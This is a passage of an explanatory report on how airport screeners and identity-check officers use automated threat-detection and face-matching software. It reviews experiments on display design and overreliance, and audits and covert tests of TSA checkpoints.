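Many airports try to counter the effect with threat image projection. The X-ray machine occasionally inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener has to respond as if it were real. The machine then identifies the threat as artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, list three purposes: to make threats appear more often, give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their performance.

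According to Huegli and colleagues, projection and covert tests together raise the share of images containing a threat to about 2–4%. This is far above the real rate but still within the range where experiments find the low-prevalence effect, so projection should reduce the effect but not eliminate it.

It may also help only with the kinds of threat it projects. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on students searching for letters. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among L shapes, with a T in only 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, helped the students find the T in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

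In the second experiment, 160 students had to look for both a T and an O. When all the extra targets were of one letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen more often, which may explain the improvement. They didn't inspect more items. They found 76% of the targets with the extra displays and 68% without. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and not from the feedback alone.

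Searching for a letter is much simpler than searching a suitcase, and a projection library contains many pictures, so the benefit may extend to more kinds of target at an airport. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people got better at finding guns and knives that differed from those in the practice images. But if the result for letters also holds for baggage, projecting images of conventional weapons will do little to help screeners find an unfamiliar kind of bomb, and could lead them to look elsewhere.

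Projection also affects what screeners learn about the detection software. If the software marks every projected bomb, screeners will see a better detection rate than it achieves with real bombs, and may trust unmarked bags too much. If it never marks projected bombs, they will learn that unmarked bags are often dangerous and that alarms are always false. For screeners' trust to be well founded, the software would have to mark projected threats about as often as it marks real ones of the same kind.

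### Searching every marked bag

In some countries, screeners resolve alarms on screen, while in others the bag goes straight to a search (CASRA, *Science & Security*, 2019). Hättenschwiler and colleagues suggested considering sending bags directly to a search, and Huegli and colleagues recommended it in 2022 and 2025.

Their case is strongest for bombs hidden in electronics. If the screeners in the 2022 experiment had sent every marked image to a search and kept their decisions on the unmarked ones, they would have stopped 85% of the bombs in trays instead of about 54%, and 80% of the bombs in bags instead of 39%. A direct search would also reduce the harm from misplaced marks, since a colleague who opens the bag to check a harmless object may find the knife beside it. Direct searches would help less with bombs that have visible parts, because the screeners in 2025 already found at least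 90% of them.

The cost depends mainly on how many harmless bags the software marks. Huegli and colleagues put the false alarm rate of scanners that X-ray a bag from several angles at 6% to 20%. They expected scanners based on computed tomography to get below 5%. Take a lane that handles 1,500 harmless bags a day, and assume that a search takes three minutes:

| Harmless bags marked | Searches a day | Officer hours |
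|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 3.75 |
| 9% | 135 | 6.75 |
| 20% | 300 | 15 |

At the false alarm rate in the middle row, searching every marked bag would occupy most of another officer's shift. At a rate of 20%, it would require about two more officers and would probably hold up the queue. With on-screen resolution, screeners who dismissed false alarms as often as those in the 2022 experiment would send only 11 to 18 of the middle row's 135 bags to a search. Searching those bags would take less than an hour.

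Huegli and colleagues argue that if the false alarm rate is 5% or less, airports could search every marked bag without adding staff. This is plausible only where the officers who search bags have several spare hours a day. Airports might recover some of the time spent on these searches, because passengers who can leave electronics in their bags unpack faster and put fewer items on the belt.

The benefit looks much smaller given how rare bombs are. Suppose 1 bag in 10 million contains a bomb hidden in electronics, and the software and screeners perform as they did with electronics in the bag. Searching every marked bag would then take about 2 million extra searches, or 100,000 hours of work, for each additional bomb found. An agency could still consider this worthwhile, since one bomb can kill hundreds of people and the prospect of a search may deter attackers.

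The calculation also assumes that the search always finds the bomb. Nobody opened a bag in these experiments, so the experiments didn't measure how well searches work. An officer who opens 135 marked bags a day and finds nothing dangerous faces the same rare-target problem as the screener, and could search less carefully as a result. A rule that takes the decision away from the screener might then only shift the cry-wolf effect to the officer who searches the bags.

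A step-by-step protocol for resolving alarms on screen offers a middle course. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018) tested such a protocol and concluded that it could further improve detection with three-dimensional images. Telling screeners more about how the software fails may also help. Where false alarms are few, though, the evidence for direct search is stronger, at least for explosives that screeners find hard to recognise.

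### Software that recognises guns and knives

Most of these experiments simulated software for detecting explosives, but airports are starting to use software that also marks guns, knives and other prohibited items. DHS demonstrated such an algorithm at Las Vegas airport in the summer of 2022. It intended the algorithm to complement officers' existing procedures, but expected that it could also reduce direct intervention by officers and the number of searches (Airport Improvement, 2022). *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (Bielby, 2026) reported in January that the airport had begun deploying similar software to help staff evaluate X-ray images.

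Evidence on how screeners use this software lags behind its introduction. *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis*, a notice that CASRA published in June 2025, describes an eye-tracking study that measures, among other things, how long airport security officers look at threats with and without the software's marks. CASRA was still analysing the data then, and its list of publications doesn't include the results. The closest published evidence is the 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, in which an aid for finding guns and knives helped students but not certified screeners. That aid never missed a weapon, so the experiment couldn't show what screeners do when a weapon goes unmarked.

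This matters because some airports may stop showing officers the unmarked images. In April 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference certified software made by Smiths Detection for uses including "alarm-only screening workflows", according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. The name implies that officers look only at images with an alarm and the software clears the other bags.

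The case for searching every marked bag does not support alarm-only screening, in which screeners inspect only the images the software marks. Huegli and colleagues want screeners to keep inspecting all images because the software still misses some bombs that people can see. Alarm-only screening may be safe if new software misses very little, but that has to be shown for each kind of threat. With the software in the 2025 experiment, alarm-only screening would have let through all 16 unmarked bombs, while the screeners found at least 60% of them.

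## Experiments on displays and procedures

An agency that gives officers an AI system also decides what the screen shows, when it shows it, and what the officer has to do first. A good design would help people reject the system's wrong outputs without rejecting its right ones. Most designs that researchers have tried do this only slightly or not at all.

### Stating the machine's accuracy

Suppliers advertise how accurate their algorithms are, and an agency might pass these figures on so that officers know how far to trust a verdict. The first of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* tested whether this helps. Ninety-four people recruited from German universities judged 192 pairs of male faces, a quarter of them without help. For the rest, they saw verdicts from Facenet, a freely available face algorithm that was right about 93% of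 the time. The screen listed the algorithm's accuracy as 95% for some of these pairs, 70% for others, and unknown for the remainder, although the algorithm was the same throughout.

People did best on average when the accuracy was unknown, but the differences between the three labels could easily be chance. Compared with no help, the verdicts clearly improved accuracy when the label said 95% or "unknown", and narrowly failed to do so when it said 70%. The odds in the study's statistical model work out as follows for a typical person and a typical pair:

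| Stated accuracy | Person right when the verdict is right | Person right when the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

If the pattern is real, a high figure made people less willing to reject wrong predictions, with almost no benefit. But only 14 of the 192 pairs came with a wrong prediction. The faces were also fairly easy to compare. Without help, 30 of the 94 people scored higher than the algorithm, so many had little to gain from it.

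In Carragher and Hancock's earlier study, volunteers also did about as well when they didn't know the machine's accuracy as when they did. Neither study's volunteers were told how often a "match" was right and how often a "mismatch" was. At a checkpoint these two figures are very far apart, so an officer who knows only the overall accuracy could trust mismatches far too much.

### When mismatches are rare

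The second experiment varied the proportion of mismatches, or pairs showing two different people. The 78 participants judged three sets of 40 pairs, with 50%, 10% and 5% mismatches, without knowing these proportions. The algorithm was wrong on three pairs in each set. Neither overall accuracy nor people's response to the algorithm's wrong verdicts changed reliably, but people were more inclined to answer "match" when mismatches were rare.

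This is weak evidence that rarity does no harm. The 10% set contained four mismatches and the 5% set only two, one of which carried a wrong verdict. According to the study's model, people got a typical mismatch right about 87% of the time in the balanced set, 64% in the 10% set and 87% again in the 5% set. It is hard to see why rarity would lower accuracy at 10% but not at 5%, so the figures probably depend on which few faces ended up in each set.

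In an older experiment without a machine, Papesh and Goldinger (2014, as described by Mueller and colleagues) found that people missed nearly half of the mismatches when 10% of pairs were mismatched, and a quarter when 50% were. Papesh and Goldinger told people whether each answer was right, while people in the newer experiment were not told. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback also strengthens the effect of rarity in visual searches. An agency that simply told officers after each traveller whether they had been right could therefore make them worse at noticing impostors.

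### Scores and verdicts

In theory, officers should do better if they know how strong the machine's evidence is. Mueller and colleagues tested this with 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, chosen to reflect the ethnic mix of London. Participants knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been right more than 99.9% of the time on earlier faces. They rated each pair on a six-point scale, first without the machine's output and then with it. For the second rating, 54 participants saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5, and another 56 saw only the machine's verdict.

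Both groups improved by nearly the same amount at telling matches from mismatches. But people who saw only verdicts used a criterion that leaned more towards "match", so they missed more mismatches. This bias was already present in the first 40 pairs and affected even the ratings they gave before seeing the machine's output. People who saw scores adjusted their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, while those who saw verdicts adjusted it by about the same amount whatever the score.

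Another 111 people judged the pairs without any machine. They leaned towards "match" more than the group with scores and about as much as the group with verdicts. The scores therefore seem to have counteracted people's tendency to answer "match" when mismatches are rare. The comparison is weakened because the researchers ran the two machine groups as consecutive studies instead of assigning people to them at random. The algorithm also made no mistakes on these faces, so the experiment couldn't test whether scores help people reject wrong outputs.

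The third experiment in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* did include wrong outputs. Its 75 participants saw the AI's verdict alone for half of 160 pairs and the verdict with a similarity percentage for the other half. The percentage raised accuracy by only about one point, and all the gain came from pairs where the verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, estimated accuracy for a typical person and pair fell from about 70% to 64%, though this drop could be chance. Participants also felt more confident in their answers when they saw the percentage.

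Most of the wrong verdicts had scores near the threshold, so people could have taken the percentage as a warning, but they didn't. People may treat a score shown next to a verdict as support for that verdict, whereas with a score alone they have to reach their own conclusion. That would explain why Mueller and colleagues got a more encouraging result.

The same team then tried showing the score only on request. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people verdicts that were right 92.5% of the time and explained that a score above 60% counted as a match. People who had to request the score did so more often when the verdict was wrong (20% of those pairs) than when it was right (12%). But their overall accuracy was no better than when the score was always shown. Those who asked were apparently already sceptical, and they often went on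 to reject a correct verdict.

An agency could use the score without relying on officers to interpret it. The software could flag pairs near the threshold and require a second document or a closer look, whether or not it reports a match. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* recommends a similar approach, in which people decide only the cases where the algorithm is uncertain. Such a rule would catch few lookalikes with high scores, and it works only if the algorithm's errors cluster near the threshold.

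### Explaining how the machine fails

*Some cues are more equal than others* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2020) examined whether people use a detection system better when they know why it makes mistakes. In the experiment, 120 psychology students looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of cabin bags while the system put a frame around suspicious objects. The system was right about 91% of the time for half of the students and 72% for the rest. All of the students knew that it could be wrong, and half also read an explanation that the algorithm may mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike.

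The explanation did not help students find weapons, and it slowed them down. With the explanation, they took 1.6 seconds instead of 1.4 to report a weapon. When they used the less reliable system, they took 4.5 seconds instead of 3.5 to clear a harmless bag. Their trust in the system did not change, and their estimates of its reliability did not become more accurate. On average, students thought that the 91% system was right about 71% of the time and the 72% system about 62%, even though they had practised on 32 images with feedback.

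The explanation was short and students only read it. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest testing longer, interactive training with examples of harmless objects that the system marks. Another of their results supports such training. Half of the students saw false alarms on objects that resembled weapons, such as a part of a suitcase that looked like a gun, while the other half saw them on objects that did not, such as a plastic box. Both groups saw the same number of false alarms, but d' was 2.14 in the first group and 2.57 in the second.

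The number of false alarms a scanner produces is therefore not enough to predict how well officers will do with it. A better algorithm may stop marking plastic boxes but still mark objects that also confuse people. Officers would then get fewer false alarms, but each would be harder to resolve.

An explanation of a face-comparison verdict can be a map of the features that influenced it or a written description of them. In *Found in Translation*, Doh, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) showed people coloured similarity maps and had three language models describe the algorithm's similarity values in words. Most people found the explanations clear. Those with a technical background tended to prefer concise, well-organised text, while others valued simple language and the coloured maps. But clarity ratings don't measure whether people judge faces better, because an explanation can be clear even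 when the algorithm's verdict is wrong.

There is little evidence on how explanations affect people's actual decisions, and it is not encouraging. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment with synthetic faces by Boyd and colleagues (2022), in which showing people a machine's verdict improved their performance, but showing them maps of the image regions that influenced it did not. Kokje and colleagues also report that in other fields some explanations have helped, while others have led people to accept more wrong advice, apparently because the presence of any explanation increases trust.

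### A more trusted display, tested on TSA officers

Hardly any experiments on machine-aided face matching have used working officers. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, recruited 152 TSA officers at airports in Arizona, Nevada and California and analysed the results of 146. They tested the Multisource AI Scorecard Table, a checklist of nine criteria adapted from US standards for intelligence reports. The criteria include whether a system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty and explains its logic.

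The researchers built two versions of a simulated identity check, and 73 officers used each. In both, the officer first judged an ID photograph and a "live" photograph alone, then saw the machine's verdict and made a final decision. The plain version gave only the verdict and the expiry date of the ID. The richer version met more of the criteria:

- It showed the machine's confidence and warned the officer when this was low.
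- It flagged expired or possibly altered documents.
- A details page highlighted the facial features behind the verdict, described the people in the training photographs, and reported how often the officer and the machine agreed.

Officers gave the richer version a trust score of 4.62 on a seven-point questionnaire, against 4.18 for the plain one. They also considered it less risky and more beneficial. On a second trust questionnaire, the difference between the versions could have been due to chance. Officers took 13.3 seconds per pair with the richer version and 11.3 with the plain one. They were right 77% of the time instead of 75%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The spread of the scores is consistent with either no improvement in accuracy or an improvement of about four percentage points.

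The extra two seconds would add 50 minutes a day in a lane with 1,500 travellers. An agency might accept that delay for a gain of four points, but not for no gain. Every group in the experiment had the machine's help, so the results can't show whether either version was better than no help.

At least 40 of the 80 pairs were difficult, many of them taken from a collection of photographs of siblings. The algorithm was right on only about 56% of the difficult pairs, and the researchers didn't tell officers this. More trust was therefore not obviously good, and Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether trust matched the algorithm's performance. An agency that chose between displays by asking officers which they trusted would pick the richer one without knowing whether it led to better decisions.

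Other experiments also found little connection between trust ratings and performance. Among participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiment who saw the machine's verdicts, scores on a ten-question scale of trust in AI had almost no correlation with accuracy or with how much the machine helped them. The students in Chavaillaz and colleagues' experiment noticed that one system was more reliable than the other, but did not report trusting it more. Questionnaires can show whether officers are likely to resent or welcome a machine, but to find out whether officers use it well, an agency has to test them on cases with known answers.

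### Judging first

People who see the AI's verdict straight away may treat it as a starting point and look less carefully at the faces. Two procedures are meant to prevent this. In one, people see the verdict only if they ask for it. In the other, they must commit to an answer before seeing it.

Kokje and colleagues tested the first procedure on 80 people, who asked for the verdict on about 27% of pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they always saw it. The study's model gives these estimates for a typical person and pair:

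| | Person right when the machine is right | Person right when the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict always shown | 96% | 69% |
| On request, person did not ask | 94% | 81% |
| On request, person asked | 97% | 62% |

People who did not see the machine's verdict avoided being misled by its mistakes but also lost some of its help. Those who asked to see it were probably unsure, and so inclined to accept it. The machine therefore has the most influence on decisions about the faces that people find hardest. That is sensible if the machine is accurate on those faces, but risky if it also tends to get them wrong.

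In the second procedure, 86 people judged each pair alone and saw the machine's verdict only if it contradicted them. They could then change their answer. The same people also judged some pairs with the verdict on screen from the start and others without a machine. The machine alone would have made 75 mistakes in 1,000 pairs. Converted to the same scale, people's mistakes were as follows:

| Mistakes per 1,000 pairs | Verdict shown from the start | Judge first, verdict only after disagreement |
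|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 56 | 40 |
| Saw a wrong verdict and accepted it | 21 | 9 |
| Made the machine's mistake independently and saw no verdict | n/a | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

With this procedure, people were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the face algorithm at 92.5%. Groups of people working with a face algorithm rarely outperform it. But the improvement over showing the algorithm's verdict from the start was not statistically significant.

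Kokje and colleagues conclude from their experiments as a whole that delaying the machine's verdict can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct verdicts. In total, however, people who judged each pair before seeing the verdict rejected fewer correct verdicts, and the machine's mistakes that they missed rose from 21 to 28 per 1,000 pairs. On 26% of the pairs that the machine got wrong, the person had already made the same mistake, so no message appeared to prompt a second look. Of the people who had correctly judged a pair that the machine got wrong, 16% then switched to the machine's answer.

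Each participant saw only three wrong verdicts per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain. The result still matters for security because the machine's mistakes include false matches, and a procedure can reduce total mistakes while admitting more impostors.

Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment also judged the faces before seeing the machine's answer, but they gave up 31% to 45% of their correct answers when the machine was wrong. The faces were harder to judge than those in Kokje and colleagues' experiment, and participants could no longer see them when the machine's answer appeared. Their first answers were also right less often (65% against about 88%). Committing to an answer first may protect a correct judgement only when people can see the faces well enough to have good reason for it.

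Having officers at a podium judge first would also create many needless disagreements with the machine. Participants in Kokje and colleagues' study contradicted about 11% of the machine's correct verdicts and kept their answer 41% of the time when they did. Officers who did the same with 1,500 genuine travellers a day would disagree with the machine about 160 times and wrongly reject about 65 people. The real numbers would probably be lower because officers expect nearly everyone to be genuine, but an agency would still need a quick way to settle the disagreements.

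### Combining two independent judgements

In all of these procedures, a person has to weigh the machine's evidence against their own, which people do inefficiently. The alternative is to have the person and the machine compare the faces separately and to combine their results with a formula. In the best-known test of this idea, described by NIST in 2018, 184 people rated 20 very difficult pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, and four algorithms compared the same pairs. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Study Validates Face Recognition Experts*, the participants included 57 forensic facial examiners, who compare faces for criminal investigations and trials, 30 reviewers with less training, and 13 "super-recognizers" with exceptional natural ability. The others were 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students.

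The trained professionals outperformed the fingerprint examiners and students, and the best algorithm performed about as well as the professionals. Combining one examiner with the best algorithm gave better results than combining two examiners. The researchers combined the ratings afterwards, so the examiners never saw the algorithm's answers. NIST notes that the study did not test the method in real casework.

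Averaging two judges' ratings can be more accurate than either judge alone because the average reflects how strong each one's evidence is, and nobody has to decide which judge is right. Suppose an officer and a machine both rate pairs of faces from 1 (certainly the same person) to 5 (certainly different people), and an average above 3 counts as "different". The first pair shows different people. The machine wrongly rates it 2.8, but the officer notices a different ear shape and rates it 4.6. The average is 3.7, which is correct because the officer's rating is further from 3 than the machine's. The second pair shows the same person. The officer wrongly rates it 3.4 and the machine rates it 1.2, so the average is 2.3, which is also correct.

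Averaging fails if one judge is much worse than the other. Suppose the two make independent errors and their ratings have the same amount of random variation. The sensitivity of the average is then

d'average = (d'human + d'machine) / √2

An equally weighted average of the two judgments is more sensitive than the machine alone only if the officer's d' is more than about 41% of the machine's. An officer with a d' of 1.5 and a machine with a d' of 2.5 reach 2.8 together, close to the 2.9 possible with ideal weights. But if the machine's d' is 5, averaging in the same officer's judgment lowers it to 4.6. Giving the officer less weight avoids the loss, but even ideal weights raise d' only to about 5.2.

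In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) measured how close in accuracy the two judges have to be. They reanalysed the 2018 ratings, along with ratings of 84 other pairs by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners. They scored accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen pair of the same person gets a higher similarity rating than a randomly chosen pair of different people. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The 2018 test had 12 matching and 8 mismatching pairs, so the best algorithm's AUC of 0.958 is equivalent to ranking the matching pair higher in 92 of the 96 possible combinations of one matching and one mismatching pair.

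| Average AUC | 73 people, 84 pairs | 184 people, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people close enough to the machine averaged with it | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People in the best possible pairs, no machine | 0.973 | 0.961 |
| People in random pairs, no machine | 0.946 | 0.874 |

Combining a person's judgments with the machine's could improve on the machine alone, even when the person was clearly less accurate. People usually made the result worse if they scored more than 0.092 below the machine in the test with 84 pairs, or more than 0.188 below it in the 2018 test. Converted to d', these cut-offs are about 65% and 43% of the machine's sensitivity. The 2018 figure is close to the theoretical 41%. The other is higher, as one would expect if people and the machine tended to make mistakes on the same faces. In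 the 2018 test, averaging everyone's judgments with the machine's gave a lower mean score than the machine alone.

Phillips and colleagues therefore propose averaging the person's and the machine's answers only when the person is accurate enough, and otherwise using the machine's answer alone. The rule probably works somewhat less well than their results suggest, because they chose the cut-off that worked best on the data they used to test it. Their algorithms also date from about 2015 to 2017. If a current algorithm made no mistakes on these faces, people could not improve on its answers, although an officer could still help with twins, poor photographs and other cases that are hard for the algorithm.

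### What combining judgements would cost

To keep the two judgements independent, the podium screen would have to hide the match result until the officer had entered a rating. People in the test with 84 pairs had 30 seconds to view each pair. At that pace, a lane with 1,500 travellers a day would need 12.5 hours of officer time for the ratings alone, or about two hours at five seconds each. Officers should already be doing some of this looking, but much of it would be new work.

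The agency would also have to test each officer to decide whose ratings to use, and repeat the tests when it changed the algorithm. It would need a threshold for the combined score that suits a place where impostors are extremely rare. AUC doesn't provide one, because it measures how well a judge ranks pairs, not how many genuine travellers a particular threshold would stop.

Under this arrangement a formula decides whether the faces match, and the officer supplies evidence for that decision instead of making it. Officers would still need a way to act on evidence that the formula ignores, such as a wrong date of birth.

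Combining judgements only for scores near the threshold would take less time. If 2% of travellers fell into this range, a lane would have 30 such cases a day, which would take 15 minutes at 30 seconds each. The officer's rating would also affect the decision most in these cases, because the machine's evidence is weak. But officers would know that every case they saw was doubtful, and the experiments did not test how this would affect their ratings.

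An agency can improve face matching without a machine by combining people's answers. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had participants do the same face-matching task three times. Combining two of a person's own answers improved accuracy, and combining three improved it more. Spreading the sessions over three weeks gave no additional benefit. Combining answers from different people helped more than combining one person's own. An officer who is unsure about a traveller is therefore likely to gain more from asking a colleague who hasn't heard the officer's opinion than from looking again.

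### Selection, training and feedback

Selecting people who are good at matching faces has the best support of the measures that concern staff. Mueller and colleagues found that people who matched faces well alone also made better use of the machine's verdicts, gaining a larger share of the improvement available to them (a correlation of 0.37). Carragher and Hancock had earlier found no such link with the improvement in sensitivity, so it is uncertain whether better matchers benefit more from the machine. They are still better without it, which matters most where the officer's judgement is the only safeguard. A selection test has to be long enough to separate ability from luck, and 20 pairs are probably too few.

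The forensic examiners' results show how well trained specialists perform, but not how much of that comes from training, since people with a talent for faces may be more likely to become examiners. The evidence on passport officers is mixed. White and colleagues found that officers in Sydney were no better than students. According to Mueller and colleagues, Wirth and Carbon found that German passport officers outperformed novices, but that longer-serving officers did worse. Initial training may have helped the German officers, and its effect may then have faded, but the study did not follow the same people over time.

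People's trust in a machine tends to change as they use it. Hua and colleagues report that in the 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, almost half of those who had not trusted the machine to help said afterwards that it had helped. That was a reasonable conclusion, since the machine was right 95% of the time, but it doesn't mean that they had learned to recognise its mistakes. Fysh and Bindemann's participants became more easily misled by wrong labels after a long run of correct ones.

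To learn when a machine fails, officers need to see it fail and find out that it did. False matches in real checks are seldom discovered, so the agency would have to insert known mismatches into the work, including some that the machine wrongly accepts. This would resemble the projection of threats into bag images. It might also counter the tendency to miss mismatches because they are rare, as it seems to do for rare targets in visual search, but researchers would have to test it with faces and with officers who use the machine every day.

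### The design choices compared

| Design choice | Effect on decisions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the machine's overall accuracy | No reliable gain; a high figure may make wrong verdicts harder to reject | Moderate for no large gain, weak for harm; volunteers only |
| Show a similarity score beside the verdict | Gain of about one point on average; no help with wrong verdicts | Moderate; several experiments with volunteers |
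| Show a score instead of a verdict | Less leaning towards "match", same sensitivity | Weak to moderate; groups not randomly assigned, machine never wrong |
| Explain why the machine fails | Slower decisions, no better detection | Weak to moderate; one student experiment with a short text |
| Add confidence, warnings and details to the display | More trust on one of two questionnaires, slower decisions, no clear gain in accuracy | Moderate; 146 TSA officers, but a weak algorithm |
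| Show the verdict only on request | Fewer wrong verdicts accepted when people don't ask, but less help from right ones; no overall gain | Moderate for no overall gain; one experiment |
| Judge first, see the verdict only after disagreement | Fewer right verdicts rejected, but more of the machine's mistakes get through | Weak; three wrong verdicts per person and condition |
| Combine independent ratings by formula | Can beat both judges if their abilities are close; can do harm if they are not | Strong on stored photographs, with older algorithms; untested at checkpoints |
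| Select people who match faces well | Better unaided decisions, and possibly better use of the machine | Strong for unaided matching, mixed for use of the machine |
| Insert known mismatches and give feedback | Might teach officers to recognise wrong verdicts | Indirect; based on visual search and bag screening |

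## What audits and covert tests of working checkpoints show

The people in the experiments knew someone was testing them, and most met a target every few minutes. Officers at a working checkpoint can go for years without meeting a real threat, and they have a queue in front of them. Auditors can study that setting directly by reading an agency's records and contracts and comparing what staff do with the written procedure. They can also run covert tests, in which testers try to get a mock weapon or a false identity past officers who don't know about the test.

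The main advantage of a covert test is that officers don't know they are being tested, so they respond with the habits they have formed over thousands of harmless travellers. But each attempt gives the auditors only one result, whereas each screener in one of the baggage experiments judged more than 500 images. The auditors also choose what the testers carry, so the failure rate depends on how hard they make the test. And they can't change one thing at a time, as an experimenter would, to find out why a tester got through.

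A covert test can show whether officers trust a machine too much only if the auditors record the machine's output separately from the officer's decision. Suppose 100 testers present someone else's licence and 20 get through. The machine may have wrongly matched those 20, and officers accepted every match. Or it may have flagged all 100, and officers cleared 20 of them as false alarms. The failure rate is the same in both cases, but the first checkpoint needs a better algorithm or a stricter threshold, while the second needs officers to take alerts more seriously.

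### Covert tests of bag and body screening

The best-known results come from the DHS Inspector General, an internal watchdog who audits TSA and the department's other agencies. ABC News reported in June 2015 that the Inspector General's testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If those were a random sample of similar attempts, the true failure rate would probably be between 88% and 99%.

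In one of the tests, an alarm correctly went off and an officer patted the tester down but did not find the mock explosive. A measure of how often officers follow alarms would count this as a success. One case can't show how often such searches fail, but it is a reason for caution about sending every marked bag to a search.

DHS ordered retraining for officers after the 2015 results. The Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was about 80%, a source familiar with the results said this was "in the ballpark". The details stayed secret, and International Airport Review quoted a member of the congressional committee that received the briefing reminding colleagues that it must remain classified. TSA accepted the findings, and its head at the time, David Pekoske, promised better procedures, new technology and more investment in staff.

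The two figures don't show that screening improved between 2015 and 2017. Both came from leaks, and the second is a reporter's number that was only roughly confirmed. The testers may also have used easier or harder items the second time. Neither figure describes today's checkpoints well, because TSA has since changed many of its scanners.

The figures also look far worse than those from the baggage experiments, in which screeners found at least 90% of bombs with visible parts. Threats are rarer at checkpoints, which probably explains some of the gap, because about a quarter of the experimental images contained a threat. But the screeners in the experiments only had to judge images, while a tester at a checkpoint may get through because of a weakness in the body scanner, the search or the procedure. The Inspector General found fault with officers, equipment and procedures in both rounds. Outsiders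 don't know how many failures each caused, so they can't use the totals to estimate how often officers were wrong to trust a machine.

More recent undercover tests raised serious concerns about checkpoint screening and led to a report that TSA's own leaders could not read in full. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Inspector General issued the final version on 1 November 2025. The investigators questioned whether a 2025 relaxation of screening procedures had outpaced the technology's ability to detect threats. CBS News did not give a failure rate.

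DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people: three members of Congress, seven DHS employees, two employees of the Inspector General's office and one person in the Executive Office of the President. TSA's leaders were not among them. Federal law and DHS policy give an agency 90 days to say whether it agrees with an audit and what it will do. CBS News reported in late March 2026 that TSA had still not responded, almost five months after the report came out.

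Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had told Congress under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. The Inspector General, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to TSA on 4 March that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. His office had been asking DHS to lift the restriction so it could discuss the problem with the agency that had to fix it.

Such a delay matters because covert tests are one of the few ways to discover what a machine and an officer both miss. If TSA's managers can't read the results, they can't warn officers which of the machine's all-clears to doubt, or change a procedure that relies on the machine to detect things it detects poorly. Officers would go on trusting the equipment as they did before the tests.

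### The purchase of CT scanners

Auditors can also find problems before any officer has used a machine, by comparing what an agency bought with what it needed. The Inspector General did this for the CT scanners that TSA uses on cabin bags, in a 2021 audit summarised in HSToday's *DHS Did Not Effectively Oversee TSA's Acquisition of Computed Tomography Systems*. TSA's 2018 requirements covered detection, safety, availability and throughput (how many bags a scanner can handle in a given time).

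TSA had installed 300 CT scanners that detected threats better than the older machines but did not meet the throughput requirement. DHS had let TSA install them although they missed some key performance targets. The scanners needed a detection upgrade almost immediately after purchase, and TSA added it before DHS had assessed it. TSA planned to spend more than $1.2 billion on buying and maintaining CT scanners. The Inspector General warned that over $700 million of future spending could go to machines that might never fully meet TSA's needs. DHS agreed with all three of the audit's recommendations.

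Both problems could affect how officers use the scanners, though the audit didn't examine this. A slow scanner lengthens the queue, which gives officers a reason to spend less time on each alarm. An upgrade to the detection software can change which objects the scanner marks and how often it is right. Officers who have learned that a certain kind of alarm is nearly always false may keep dismissing it after the upgrade makes it more reliable. To prevent this, the agency would have to test the new software and tell officers what has changed.

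DHS has since weakened the kind of oversight that the Inspector General found lacking. In October 2025 it decided to dissolve the office that supervised its major purchases, including the CT scanners and the podium devices for identity checks. GAO found that in January 2026 officials were unsure how much oversight would continue. By May the department had restored at least one part of the office. Eight of the 27 programmes that GAO reviewed had lost at least a fifth of their staff in the 2025 financial year.

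### Speed and missing counts in the identity check

Identity checks have a much shorter history of outside testing. The most detailed public review of TSA's face matching is a May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that began the project in 2019. According to the report, a checkpoint can process more than 400 travellers an hour with one-to-many matching, in which travellers show no document, compared with about 180 when officers check identities by hand.

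That is about 9 seconds per traveller instead of 20. For 1,500 travellers, it would reduce total podium time from more than eight hours to less than four. The face comparison may account for only a small part of this gain. TSA's podium device took 23 seconds per check in DHS's laboratory tests, no faster than the manual figure. Most of the time saved with one-to-many matching therefore probably comes from not having to handle a document. The travellers who use it have also enrolled in advance, and many probably fly often and know what to do.

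Nine seconds also leaves the officer little time to check the machine. People in experiments usually take five or six seconds to compare two faces, so an officer who compared every pair would have three or four seconds for everything else. We can't tell from the speed figures alone whether a lane is fast because the machine has made the officer's work easier or because the officer has stopped checking its results.

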